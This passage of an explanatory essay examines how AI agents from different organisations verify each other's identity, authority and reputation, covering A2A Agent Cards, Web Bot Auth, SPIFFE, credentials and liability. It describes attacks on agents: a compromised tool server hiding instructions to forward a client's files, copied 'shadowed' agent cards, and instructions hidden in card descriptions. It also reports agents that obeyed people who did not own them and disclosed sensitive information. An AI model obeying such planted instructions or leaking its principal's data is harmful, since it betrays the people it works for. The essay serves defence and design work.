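# Trust Between AI Agents: Whether Knowing the Developer or Operator Is Enough, or Reputation Is Also Needed

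## What an agent needs to know before it relies on another

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or dealing with others. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that lets it search, send messages, make payments and store notes on earlier work. Companies first used agents internally, for code or paperwork. Some agents now also buy, sell and exchange data with agents that belong to somebody else, which raises the old commercial problem of when to rely on a stranger and on what evidence.

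Suppose an exporter's purchasing agent needs a set of supply contracts translated into Portuguese by the next morning. It searches a public directory and finds a translation agent that offers a good price but that it has never dealt with. The contracts are confidential and contain prices, penalty clauses and the names of other suppliers. Should the purchasing agent send them?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that bear on such a choice, and several of them make this job riskier to delegate. The translation is hard to verify, because an exporter who could check the Portuguese clause by clause would hardly need a translator. The job is also partly irreversible, since the exporter can order a second translation but cannot undo the leak of a price list to a competitor. And the translator needs the full text, including the secrets. The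 exporter's agent could instead do the job itself, pass it to a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows fully, or go back to an outside agent that has already earned its trust. The evidence about the stranger has to be good enough to justify choosing it over these alternatives.

The example is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. Walmart, for instance, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. The use of agents has advanced faster in payments. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to buy things for them through Mastercard.

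### The parties behind an agent

Up to four organisations may be behind the translation agent. The model developer (perhaps a large AI laboratory) trained the underlying AI model. The developer (perhaps a small software studio that specialises in legal language) built the agent from that model by adding instructions, tools and memory. The operator (perhaps a hosting company) deploys the agent and runs it day to day. The principal (perhaps a translation bureau that takes the orders and collects the fee) is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The exporter is the principal of its own purchasing agent. It has no authority over the translation agent, which is its counterparty, the agent on the other side of the deal.

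Each of the four can fail the exporter separately. The laboratory may have released a model that garbles conditional clauses. The studio may have added a tool that copies every document to an outside dictionary service. The hosting company may keep logs longer than it promised, and the bureau may sell what it learns. The exporter can therefore learn something about the agent's likely command of Portuguese from a directory entry that advertises a famous model, but almost nothing about who will see the contracts.

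Reid and colleagues describe suppliers of ready-made agents whose engineers sometimes work inside the customer's organisation and tailor the agent there, which blurs the line between developer and operator. The law does not yet settle who is responsible either. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a summary of a workshop at the Institute for Security and Technology, records that participants wanted rules that fix in advance who is responsible for each stage, from configuring the model to deploying the agent. Without such rules, the exporter can't assume that the best-known company in the chain is the one that will pay.

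### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the relying party's belief that the other agent will do what it should, and trustworthiness is whether that agent actually will. For a software agent, "belief" means whatever estimate drives its choice. The two can differ, so the exporter may send its contracts to a service that leaks them or turn away a good translator. Tomašev and colleagues call the task of matching trust to trustworthiness "trust calibration". *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) adds that trust is a judgement about a particular context. An agent that deserves to be trusted with translating a brochure may not be trustworthy enough to see a contract.

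AI agents can badly misjudge when to rely on another agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested an orchestrating agent, which hands out work to subordinate agents, when it could see a label identifying the agent that had produced an answer. When a subordinate agent contradicted a risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average.

### Four questions about a stranger

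Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, start from much the same situation, in which an unfamiliar agent offers a service. They list what a cautious customer might ask for: a history of successful transactions, endorsements, verification of the model and its set-up, and a certificate from a recognised authority. Such evidence bears on four separate questions.

1. Who is behind the agent?
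2. What is running?
3. How has it behaved before?
4. What happens if it fails?

The tools for finding out who is behind an agent are the most mature. Authentication checks that a party is who it claims to be, usually by having it prove that it holds a secret key. A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder of a key. For example, a chamber of commerce could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to the translation bureau. The purchasing agent checks the chamber's signature and then asks the translation agent to sign a fresh message with that key. If both checks succeed, whoever answered holds the bureau's key. Protocols differ in how they carry out these checks and in what they tie the key to.

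Once the bureau is known to be a real company, the company must still be linked to this agent or to what the agent does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the two steps together identity binding and compares it to the way number plates and registries connect a car with its driver. The identity need not be public, since a trusted third party could hold it and release it only for legal action.

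Authentication does not show that the bureau has authorised its agent to take this job on these terms, and the tools for checking authorisation are much weaker. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank graded what governments can already check when an agent acts for somebody, in November 2026. She rated the tools for authenticating the approving person as strong, those for establishing whom the agent represents as partial, and those for proving that someone may represent a company as weak. Tools for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority were still "to be built".

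Businesses have the same gap. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by a company that promotes verifiable identity for agents, describes an imagined traveller who gives her household assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 miles. The login is valid, but the airline cannot tell whether the order came from her, her husband or an intruder. The exporter's worry is confidentiality. If the translation agent promises, without the bureau's authority, to delete the contracts, the bureau may later disown the promise.

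Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, says existing internet logins answer a single question, "are you who you say you are?" A careless bureau can answer it as truthfully as a careful one. In its plans for agents, the Alliance treats verifiable authorisation as a separate requirement.

What is running depends on the agent's configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine its behaviour at a given time. Hu and colleagues describe an agent as an assemblage of such parts, any of which can change how it behaves. The bureau could switch to a cheaper model tonight, and tomorrow its key would still work and the exporter's identity check would give the same result. To detect the switch, the exporter would need an attestation, which is signed evidence of which software or model is running. Even with an attestation, the exporter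 could not be sure how the agent will behave. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent from its instances, the separate running copies that each have their own user, history and tools, and two instances of one design may behave differently. An agent may also act against the wishes of an honest owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, reports that when twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents with email accounts and file access, some agents complied with people who did not own them and disclosed sensitive information.

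A track record is the recorded outcomes of an agent's or operator's past dealings. Reputation is what others conclude from that record and use to decide whether to deal with the agent or operator. Suppose the translation agent's listing shows 400 completed jobs and an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. If most of those jobs were product brochures, the record is decent evidence of how good its Portuguese is but almost none of whether it keeps documents confidential, since a customer who didn't know about a leak would still have given five stars. The 400 jobs may also be the bureau's total, of which the present agent has done only ten.

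Parties also cheat to manipulate their records. In whitewashing, a party abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, for instance to write its own reviews. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) states that the fear of losing a reputation may not restrain anyone if a new identity is easy enough to get.

An agent also needs to know what recourse there is if the job goes wrong. Recourse is what the injured party can expect to recover through law, contract, escrow or a forfeited deposit. Authentication helps because it is hard to sue an unidentified bureau. Chan and colleagues expect counterparties to deal more readily with agents tied to a legal entity for this reason, much as identity checks on drivers reassure people who would otherwise avoid ride-sharing. But knowing who the bureau is doesn't guarantee recovery. The bureau may be insolvent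 or abroad, or its terms may cap damages at the price of the translation, and the exporter would still have to prove where the leak occurred. A stake, which is a deposit that the agent or its operator forfeits for proven misconduct, can pay out even if nobody ever learns who put it up.

### Inside one organisation and beyond it

Most of these questions have easy answers when one company owns both agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least common governance that any two agents in them share, and the simplest is a single organisation. If the exporter runs its own translation agent, it chose the supplier, set the instructions, keeps the logs and can switch the agent off. Trust here is by provenance: the exporter knows the agent directly. Recourse hardly arises, since the company would be suing itself. (None of this makes the translation correct. *Trusting Trust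 in AI Software Engineering Agents* notes that in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems of cooperating agents, one agent's output becomes the next one's input with little check on its meaning.)

In a federation, such as a marketplace run by a trade association, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The exporter no longer knows the translation agent at first hand, but somebody vouches for it. The agreement can set how members configure their agents and who bears the loss in a dispute, and the shared infrastructure can supply identities, ratings and monitoring. All four questions are then at least partly answered, though the answers are only about as reliable as the federation's enforcement.

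On an open network without trustworthy public infrastructure, the exporter can only infer another agent's trustworthiness from its behaviour. Reid and colleagues consider this a poor method because it takes many interactions and a hostile agent can behave well for as long as it suits. They advise treating every counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it first appears. In one of their examples, an attacker compromises a community-run server that offers a translation service, among other tools, to many unrelated agents. The tools still return the expected results, but with instructions hidden inside. The exporter could receive a faultless translation with a hidden instruction for the purchasing agent to forward its files.

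Deals between agents from different organisations are difficult because neither organisation can inspect the design, configuration or logs of the other's agent, or undo on its own what its agent has handed over. Agents can strike a deal in seconds, but disputes take much longer because people and courts have to resolve them.

A company may also end up in the open setting without choosing it, when customers send agents to a service designed for people, as is now happening to airlines. Biometric Update reports that United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents, whereas Delta lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible. Common standards are some way off. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that, at an industry conference in autumn 2026, the US standards agency NIST was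 still looking for baseline requirements, starting with how to identify agents, tell them from people and establish who delegated what to them.

### Three views of what is enough

One view is that verifying who built or runs the other agent is enough, because an accountable organisation has reason to make sure its agents behave well and must answer for them if they do not. Ayers (2026), in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, comes close to this view when he argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the person or organisation behind it. But Ayers, who runs the identity-verification company Socure, also includes continuous monitoring of behaviour in his "Know Your Agent" scheme, which extends the customer checks that banks perform.

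A second view is that a track record is also needed, because two equally identifiable operators may run agents of very different quality. Tomašev and colleagues broadly take this view, since their framework for delegation allows for reputation alongside certified capabilities and checks on the finished work.

The third view is that neither identity nor reputation is enough for software that people can copy, alter and replace at will, so safety has to come from verifying and constraining the running system. Hu and colleagues are the most critical of reputation, and want protocols that limit and monitor what an agent does while it is running. On their view, the exporter should worry less about the bureau's name or its 400 jobs than about what the translation agent can do with the contracts once it has them.

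## How an agent checks who built or runs another agent

Whichever of these views is right, the exporter's purchasing agent first has to find out whose translation agent it has found. Even the 400 jobs on the listing are useless as evidence until the purchasing agent can tell that the agent now answering belongs to the bureau that did them.

### The check, step by step

Suppose that the bureau gives the translation agent a separate key and vouches for that key. Giving the agent the bureau's own secret key would be simpler, but the agent runs on a hosting company's servers, and a careful bureau would rather not leave its key there.

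The agent's server first generates a key pair, made up of a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The purchasing agent receives the public key with the bureau's name attached. This doesn't yet prove that the key belongs to the bureau, since anyone can generate a key pair and attach any name to it.

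Next, the purchasing agent sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before. With 128 random bits there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible challenges, so a repeat is practically impossible. The translation agent signs the challenge and returns the signature. If *r* is the challenge and *s* the signature, then

*s* = Sign(private key, *r*),

and the purchasing agent accepts the answer if Verify(public key, *r*, *s*) comes out true. It then knows that somebody with access to the private key produced the signature after the challenge went out. An eavesdropper with a recording of last week's exchange would fail, because last week's signature covers a different number.

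However, the agent that returns the signature may not have the key. An impostor could forward the challenge to the real translation agent and return that agent's signature as its own. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the connection as well as the challenge, as it does in TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. The impostor can then forward the encrypted messages but can't read or alter them.

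The purchasing agent now has a secure connection to the holder of a key, but it needs certificates to learn who that is. The bureau has signed one stating that the key belongs to its translation agent, and the chamber of commerce has signed another stating that the bureau's own key belongs to a company with a certain registration number. The purchasing agent already has the chamber's public key in its list of trusted issuers, so it can check the chamber's signature on the bureau's certificate and then the bureau's signature on the agent's. It must also check the dates and whether each signer had the right to issue that kind of certificate, because otherwise any company with a certificate could vouch for another company's agent. If every check passes, the chamber has vouched for the bureau and the bureau for the agent's key, though the chamber may have been careless or deceived by a fraudster.

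The last step is to check whether either certificate has been revoked. A certificate may be valid for a year, and the bureau may have lost control of its key since the certificate was issued. Issuers therefore publish lists of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones. A clean result for both certificates shows that neither issuer had revoked its certificate when it last updated its records. Someone using a stolen key will still pass if nobody has noticed the theft. If the issuer's server is down, the purchasing agent must either refuse the deal or go ahead without the answer. One way around this is to issue certificates that expire within hours, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless.

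The purchasing agent now knows that it is talking to a holder of the key that the bureau assigned to its translation agent, provided that the chamber did its work and nobody has stolen the key. The translation agent may run the same check on the purchasing agent, because it is to be paid for the translation.

### Signed Agent Cards

Current methods differ mainly in who vouches for an agent's key and what the key is tied to. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. Google introduced it in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Microsoft (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable, production-ready version. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its domain that lists the agent's name and skills, where to send it work, and what login it requires.

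A plain card is easy to abuse. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address for sending work. The exporter's contracts would then go to the attacker. An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client's model will read.

Signing the card lets clients detect tampering. The publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. It signs those bytes and attaches the signature, the name of the key and an address where clients can fetch the public key. A client puts the card into the same form and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address for sending work. TLS alone is not enough, according to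 the documentation of AG2, a toolkit for building agents, because it authenticates one connection, whereas the signature travels with the card and remains valid after a registry has stored the card and passed it on.

An impostor can write an agent card for a fictitious bureau and sign it with its own key. The survey *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that cards are self-declared and that no third party confirms their contents. The client therefore needs its own rules on which signers to accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. Signing is also optional, as API7 notes in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

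A card is also only a file, so it cannot respond to a challenge, and A2A leaves the live check to TLS. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises clients to check the server's TLS certificate and requires servers to authenticate every request, but clients must get their login credentials outside the protocol. This is the hard part for agents with no prior relationship, because the purchasing agent may have a correctly signed card and still have no way to log in.

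A2A also has no standard registry where a client can look for cards. The client can instead try the fixed address on a domain it already knows, or search a catalogue it has chosen.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is meant to help a service recognise the sender of a request. The translation agent could use it to recognise the purchasing agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on it in October 2025. In September 2026 the group adopted *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google.

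Under the draft, the caller signs each web request and includes the web address where it publishes its public keys. The receiver fetches the keys and checks the signature. Because the web address serves as the caller's identity, the caller can replace its keys and still be recognised, and the receiver can keep a log of its conduct under a name that others can't forge. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone has authorised the request. The protocol also does not prevent a caller from abandoning its address and setting up another.

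The scheme also does not use a fresh challenge unless the receiver asks for one. Instead, each signature carries a creation time and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. At minimum, the signature covers only the name of the receiving site and the caller's address. Anyone who obtains such a request can reuse its signature at the same site, with different content, until it expires. In the exporter's case, an attacker could forge an order to send the finished translation somewhere else. Callers can prevent this by also signing the method, the path and a fingerprint of the content, but the draft does not require it, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to sign.

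Revocation is also weak. An operator that loses a key can delete it from its published list, but receivers will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copy of the list. In the draft's sample list, a copy is valid for a day.

Minutes from November (IETF, 2025) show that Jonathan Hoyland objected to the design because anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. The current draft recommends that the published list carry a signature made with each key on it, which someone who had only copied the public keys could not produce. Brian Campbell suggested using TLS with certificates on both sides instead, as a cheaper solution.

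Large companies have cautiously begun to sign their agents' requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of its agent's requests and still advises sites to rely mainly on older checks, such as the network address a request comes from. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's Muse agent started signing around 12 October 2026 without announcement, and that few of its requests carried a signature by the end of that month. In *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, Akamai says it checks signatures for the websites it protects, which can then allow, delay or block the sender.

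Some agents will never show up in such a system. Loosemore (2026) warns public services in *Know Your Agent* that agents working inside a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. So a missing signature doesn't mean that the user is a person or that an agent is acting in bad faith.

### Workload identities

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) comes from data centres, where thousands of programs start and stop every hour and nobody can give each one a password manually. It gives each workload (a running program or container) a name and a short-lived certificate. The translation agent's name might be *spiffe://hosting.example/translation/legal*.

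Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE, the standard software for SPIFFE, determines which processes get a certificate. A small program on each machine inspects the process requesting one. It compares attributes such as the process's user account, the fingerprint of its container image and the cloud machine it runs on with those the operator has registered for the name on the certificate. A rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get the translation agent's certificate just by asking for it. Two workloads with certificates can then authenticate each other over TLS without a shared secret.

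TLS covers only one connection, though. If the purchasing agent's request passes through a gateway, the service behind the gateway receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is working on a proof token to identify the original caller. The caller signs a new token for each request, so someone who copies a token but lacks the private key can't use it.

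SPIFFE is the most mature of these methods. Block, the payments company, runs it in production together with WIMSE and OAuth, the standard that lets people authorize one online service to act on their account at another. But SPIFFE works best where one company controls both ends. The exporter has no reason to believe a name that a hosting company assigned to its own program unless it already trusts the hosting company's certificates. The certificate also identifies only the container, so it would remain valid if the bureau changed the instructions inside or a hostile document misdirected the agent.

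### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) best fit the chamber of commerce in the example. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that the holder can create without asking a central authority, and it leads to a document listing the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a credential in a standard format that the holder keeps in a digital wallet and presents when needed. The purchasing agent sends a challenge, and the translation agent returns the credential and a signature over the challenge.

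Because an issuer can put nearly any statement into a credential, this is the most flexible of the methods. A credential can tie a key to a registered company, a person, a membership or an insurance policy. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, the bureau could even show that it belongs to a translators' association without giving its name. (That would be poor comfort to an exporter who may want to sue.)

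This flexibility makes trust depend entirely on the issuer, because a DID on its own has no more authority than a named key pair, and a credential is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. The exporter and the bureau also have to agree on an issuer, which is easier within one trade than across the internet. Governments may become issuers too. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* mentions Estonia's plan to assign digital identities to agents and a Chinese national standard that includes unified identity management for them.

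Commercial use is at an early stage. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, has started to offer credentials that show whom a shopping agent represents and with what authority, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*. The American company Proof says it already runs identity checks and signed authorisations for agents in production, according to the same publication's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026).

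### Delegation

The translation agent needs a delegation credential to show that the bureau has allowed it to take the job. This credential is a signed grant of authority from a principal to an agent. According to Biometric Update, Eichholtzer of the World Bank said each grant should record the principal, the person who makes the grant, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the actor may act alone, how long the grant is valid and whether the actor may pass it on.

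The bureau's grant might allow the holder of the agent's key, until the end of the year, to accept legal translations worth up to €2,000 each and to promise that the documents will be deleted within 30 days. The purchasing agent checks the bureau's signature, confirms that the key in the grant is the one the bureau's agent used to answer its challenge, and compares the job with the limits. A €1,400 job passes. The grant has to be tied to the key, because otherwise anyone who copied the grant could use it.

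A limit of this kind works only if somebody checks it. The purchasing agent can see that €1,400 is less than €2,000, so the price limit holds when the deal is made. But nobody outside the hosting company can see whether the documents are still there after 30 days. The grant makes the promise binding on the bureau, which helps in a later dispute, but it does not ensure that the documents are deleted.

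OAuth can carry such a grant in a token. In the on-behalf-of version that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the token identifies the principal and the agent separately, so the service that receives it can tell that the agent is acting for somebody else. But only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. With a shared key, a counterparty can't tell one agent from another, or from an employee who has the same key.

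Things get harder when the translation agent hires a proofreading agent. Say that the exporter keeps its contracts in an online document store. It has authorised the purchasing agent to share twelve of them, and the purchasing agent grants the translation agent access to all twelve until eight in the morning. The translation agent passes on access to three of them, until six. When the proofreading agent knocks at the store, the store has to verify a chain of three grants and then challenge the proofreader to show that it holds the key in the last one. It must also confirm that nobody has withdrawn any of the grants, and that no grant is wider than the one before it. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions in the three grants, then

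*P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃.

Engineers call this scope attenuation. It keeps the proofreader away from the other nine contracts, but it doesn't identify who runs the proofreader. The chain shows only that the translation agent picked a certain key, and the exporter would have to repeat the whole identity check to learn whose key it is. An exporter worried about leaks might prefer to forbid passing on access at all.

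No production-ready standard yet supports such chains across organisations. According to Otsuka and colleagues, this is because no widely deployed token format carries the whole chain in verifiable form, and because services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If the purchasing agent grants the right to "read contracts" and the translation agent passes on the right to "process documents", a machine cannot tell whether the second right is narrower.

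### Why the operator is easier to authenticate than the developer

All these methods require a party to be present to answer a challenge when it arrives. The operator can do this because its servers run the agent and can hold a private key, and it probably already has a domain with a certificate. The developer, however, may have released the latest version months earlier and has no part in the current transaction.

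The studio can safely sign a statement about a release. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, over the code, the standard instructions and the list of tools, and signs the hash with its private key. The key itself should stay out of the software, because any customer could extract it and sign as the studio. A model developer can do the same for the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Otsuka and colleagues describe two existing tools for this, SLSA and Sigstore, which extend the signing of ordinary software to records of how a developer trained and modified a model. Model cards, in which developers describe their models, do not guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

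A signed release shows that the studio made version 4.2. The exporter also needs an attestation of the running system to check that the hosting company is using that version with the studio's instructions still in place.

This is harder to check when the model stays on the laboratory's own servers, as many commercial models do. The hosting company sends it text and gets text back, so neither the bureau nor the exporter has a file to compare with a hash. The laboratory would have to sign each answer along with the name of the model that produced it, or certify that the bureau's account was using that model at the time.

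| Party | What it would have to sign |
|---|---|
| Operator | The fresh challenge, with a key that an issuer has tied to it |
| Principal | A grant of authority to the agent's key |
| Developer | A hash of the release: code, instructions and tools |
| Model developer | A hash of the trained model, or each answer from a model that it hosts |

The problem is smaller when one company has several of these roles. Google runs its own agent on its own infrastructure, so a valid signature from Google identifies both the operator and the developer. The signature still does not identify which version of the agent sent the request.

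### How the methods compare

A serious check of the translation agent would probably combine TLS for the connection, a credential for the company and a grant for the job.

| Method | Who issues it | What it binds to the key | What it leaves unproved | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | A certificate authority | A domain, sometimes also a legal entity | Which agent is behind the domain, and what it may do | Nearly universal on the web |
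| Signed Agent Card | The agent's own publisher | The contents of the card, including the address for sending work | Whether the contents are true, and who the publisher is in law | Ready for production since version 1.0; signing is optional |
| Web Bot Auth | The caller, which publishes its own keys | A web address, usually a domain | Legal identity, good intentions and authority for the request | Early: Google and Meta sign some requests |
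| SPIFFE identity | The operator's own identity server | A software workload | The model and instructions inside, and the operator's standing with outsiders | In production inside companies |
| DID with verifiable credential | Any issuer that the checking party accepts | A legal entity, a person or an agent, as the issuer states | How carefully the issuer checked, and how the agent will behave | First commercial services |
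| Delegation credential | The principal, or a server acting for it | Limited authority from a principal | Whether the agent will keep to limits that nobody can observe | Established for a single step through OAuth; no production standard for longer chains |

### What was unsettled in November 2026

Most people working on these standards want to adapt existing ones. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by people from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies, shows how to apply WIMSE and OAuth to agents and proposes no new protocol. The US standards agency NIST received about 650 responses to its concept paper on the subject, and according to Biometric Update, more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than starting afresh.

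Despite agreement on that point, there is still no agreement on how to handle delegation. In June 2026 the IETF's OAuth group reviewed the drafts on agents and found seven on delegation alone. The minutes record a suggestion that someone combine them, followed by a question about whether it was "way too early" to do so (IETF, 2026).

At the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November, participants were still discussing what an identifier should identify. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups about the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it, a distinction Flanagan admits specialists have not always drawn very precisely. It affects what the exporter can block. If the hosting company runs fifty copies of the translation agent under one identifier and an attacker takes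 over one of them, the exporter can block all fifty or none. If each copy had its own identifier, the exporter could block just the compromised copy, but each would then have only a small part of the bureau's record. Agents that create subagents raise the same problem, because it isn't clear how much a service needs to know about a subagent that may exist for only a few seconds.

Another open question was how to record who delegated what to whom. The IETF held an exploratory session on this. The session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, set aside 45 minutes, more than half of the planned agenda, to discuss the charter of a possible working group.

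Flanagan is concerned about the privacy of the people agents serve. A website can already learn that somebody looked at flights. An agent's instructions might also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. The more reliably services can trace an agent's actions through a chain of grants to the person who started it, the more easily they can combine what they know about her. Flanagan argues that a service can often check that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it. That would be enough for a shop that has already been paid, but not for the exporter if the contracts leaked.

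## The case that an accountable developer or operator is enough

Suppose that a month after the translation job, the exporter discovers that a competitor knows its prices. The exporter has the bureau's certificate and its signed promise to delete the contracts, so it at least knows whom to sue. On the view that identity is enough, the purchasing agent had done its job once it obtained the certificate and the promise, because the bureau would have to pay for a leak and so had a reason to prevent one. The translation agent's past behavior was the bureau's concern.

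### Why the penalty should fall on a firm

An AI agent is hard to punish. It can't go to prison, it rarely has money of its own, and its operator can quickly replace it. Hu and colleagues add that the weights of its model (the numbers set by training) stay the same while it runs, so a sanction doesn't change the model. They use this point to argue against reputation systems for agents, but it is an equally good reason to penalize the companies behind the agents, which have money to lose and want to stay in business.

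Many legal scholars would therefore assign no legal responsibility to the agent itself. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI systems cause injuries. It also cites Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents, and Gabriel Weil, who has proposed a way to allocate risk to developers.

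American law's rules for human agents could also apply to AI agents. A principal is liable for what an agent does with the principal's authority, and for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. So besides the broken promise, the exporter may have a second ground for a claim if the bureau never checked how long its hosting company keeps logs.

How much care the threat of a claim produces is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost per job of a precaution that prevents leaks, *q* the chance of a leak without it, *L* the exporter's loss from a leak, and *p* the chance that the exporter can identify the bureau, prove its fault and collect. A bureau that cares only about money will take the precaution if

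*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the precaution costs €40 per job, one job in a hundred leaks without it, and a leak costs the exporter €20,000. The precaution then saves €200 per job on average, so it is well worth taking. If nobody can identify the operator, the probability *p* that it has to pay for a leak is zero, and it will skip the precaution. Authentication makes a positive *p* possible, and the precaution saves the operator money once *p* exceeds 20% (40 divided by 200). The courts therefore don't have to work very well to give the operator a reason to take the precaution, but a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that *p* is even that high.

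On this view, the exporter also doesn't need to see the agent's record, because it benefits when the bureau acts on that record. The bureau has the logs and complaints from all 400 jobs, whereas the exporter sees only an average rating of 4.8. If leaks cost the bureau money, it has a reason to use what it knows and withdraw an agent that leaks or turn down confidential work.

Identity and payment bodies care more about tracing an action to a person than about damages. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance sets out three requirements. Each agent needs durable cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it. Each transaction needs limits set by the person behind the agent. Every action must be traceable to a real person, who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. None of these requirements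 is a record of past behaviour. Shikiar thinks trust collapses if any of them is weak, so he would not accept identity without authorisation.

His warning comes from payment cards. Magnetic stripes didn't secure individual transactions, and US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014, when the industry finally moved to chips. A chip makes it harder for a stranger to spend from a shopper's account, even though it doesn't show whether the shopper is honest.

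### A known name on a new agent

Liability helps the exporter little if the bureau's terms cap damages at the €1,400 price of the translation. But a well-known bureau also risks its reputation. If its ten agents each earn it €50,000 a year and a scandal drives away a tenth of its customers, it loses €50,000 a year even if nobody sues. Because of that reputation, customers may also try a new agent with no history, much as someone who likes a company's washing machines may buy its first dishwasher.

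*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, models how a group's reputation affects its members' behaviour. Members deal with a series of partners, who know only part of each member's past and so also judge the member by what they know about the group. The group's reputation matters only because partners' knowledge is incomplete, but they must know something of a member's past for that member to gain individually by behaving well.

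The model also explains why a group's bad reputation can last. Once partners distrust a group, they offer even members with clean records only jobs that require little trust. Newcomers then gain very little from a clean record, so they have less reason to keep one. Tirole shows that one period of cheating can leave a group stuck with a bad reputation even after everyone who took part has left.

The translation bureau chooses the instructions and tools for all ten of its agents and bears all the damage to its reputation if one of them cheats. It therefore has a stronger reason to prevent misconduct than the members of Tirole's groups, who each decide for themselves whether to cheat and bear only part of the damage to the group's reputation. Tirole's model fits better where thousands of separate operators build agents on one platform or advertise the same AI model. An operator that cuts corners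 there damages a reputation it shares with the others, and they bear most of the harm.

The brand argument is probably not a case for authentication alone. A fraudster's month-old company can hold a certificate as valid as the bureau's, but the brand argument gives the exporter no reason to trust that company. Authentication only lets the exporter link a new agent to the bureau's existing record. An exporter who trusts the agent because of that record is relying on reputation, even though the reputation is the firm's and not the agent's. The liability argument is a purer case for authentication alone, because it could justify dealing with an unknown company whose assets a court could reach.

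### How much a shared model reveals

If most agents run on a few well-known models, the model developer's name could perhaps give some assurance when the operator is obscure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, except those from Chinese developers, which ran on the developers' own models. The index notes that this could make evaluation easier, because testers can concentrate on a handful of models. However, a fault in one model could affect many agents at once, perhaps including both parties to a deal.

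The figure describes big general-purpose products. The Index included only agents that attracted wide public interest or came from a major developer. It excluded agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, so it would have left out the exporter's translation agent.

Even if the same three families turned out to dominate everywhere, that would limit what the exporter could learn from them. Evidence separates good agents from bad ones only if it is more common among the good ones. By Bayes' rule,

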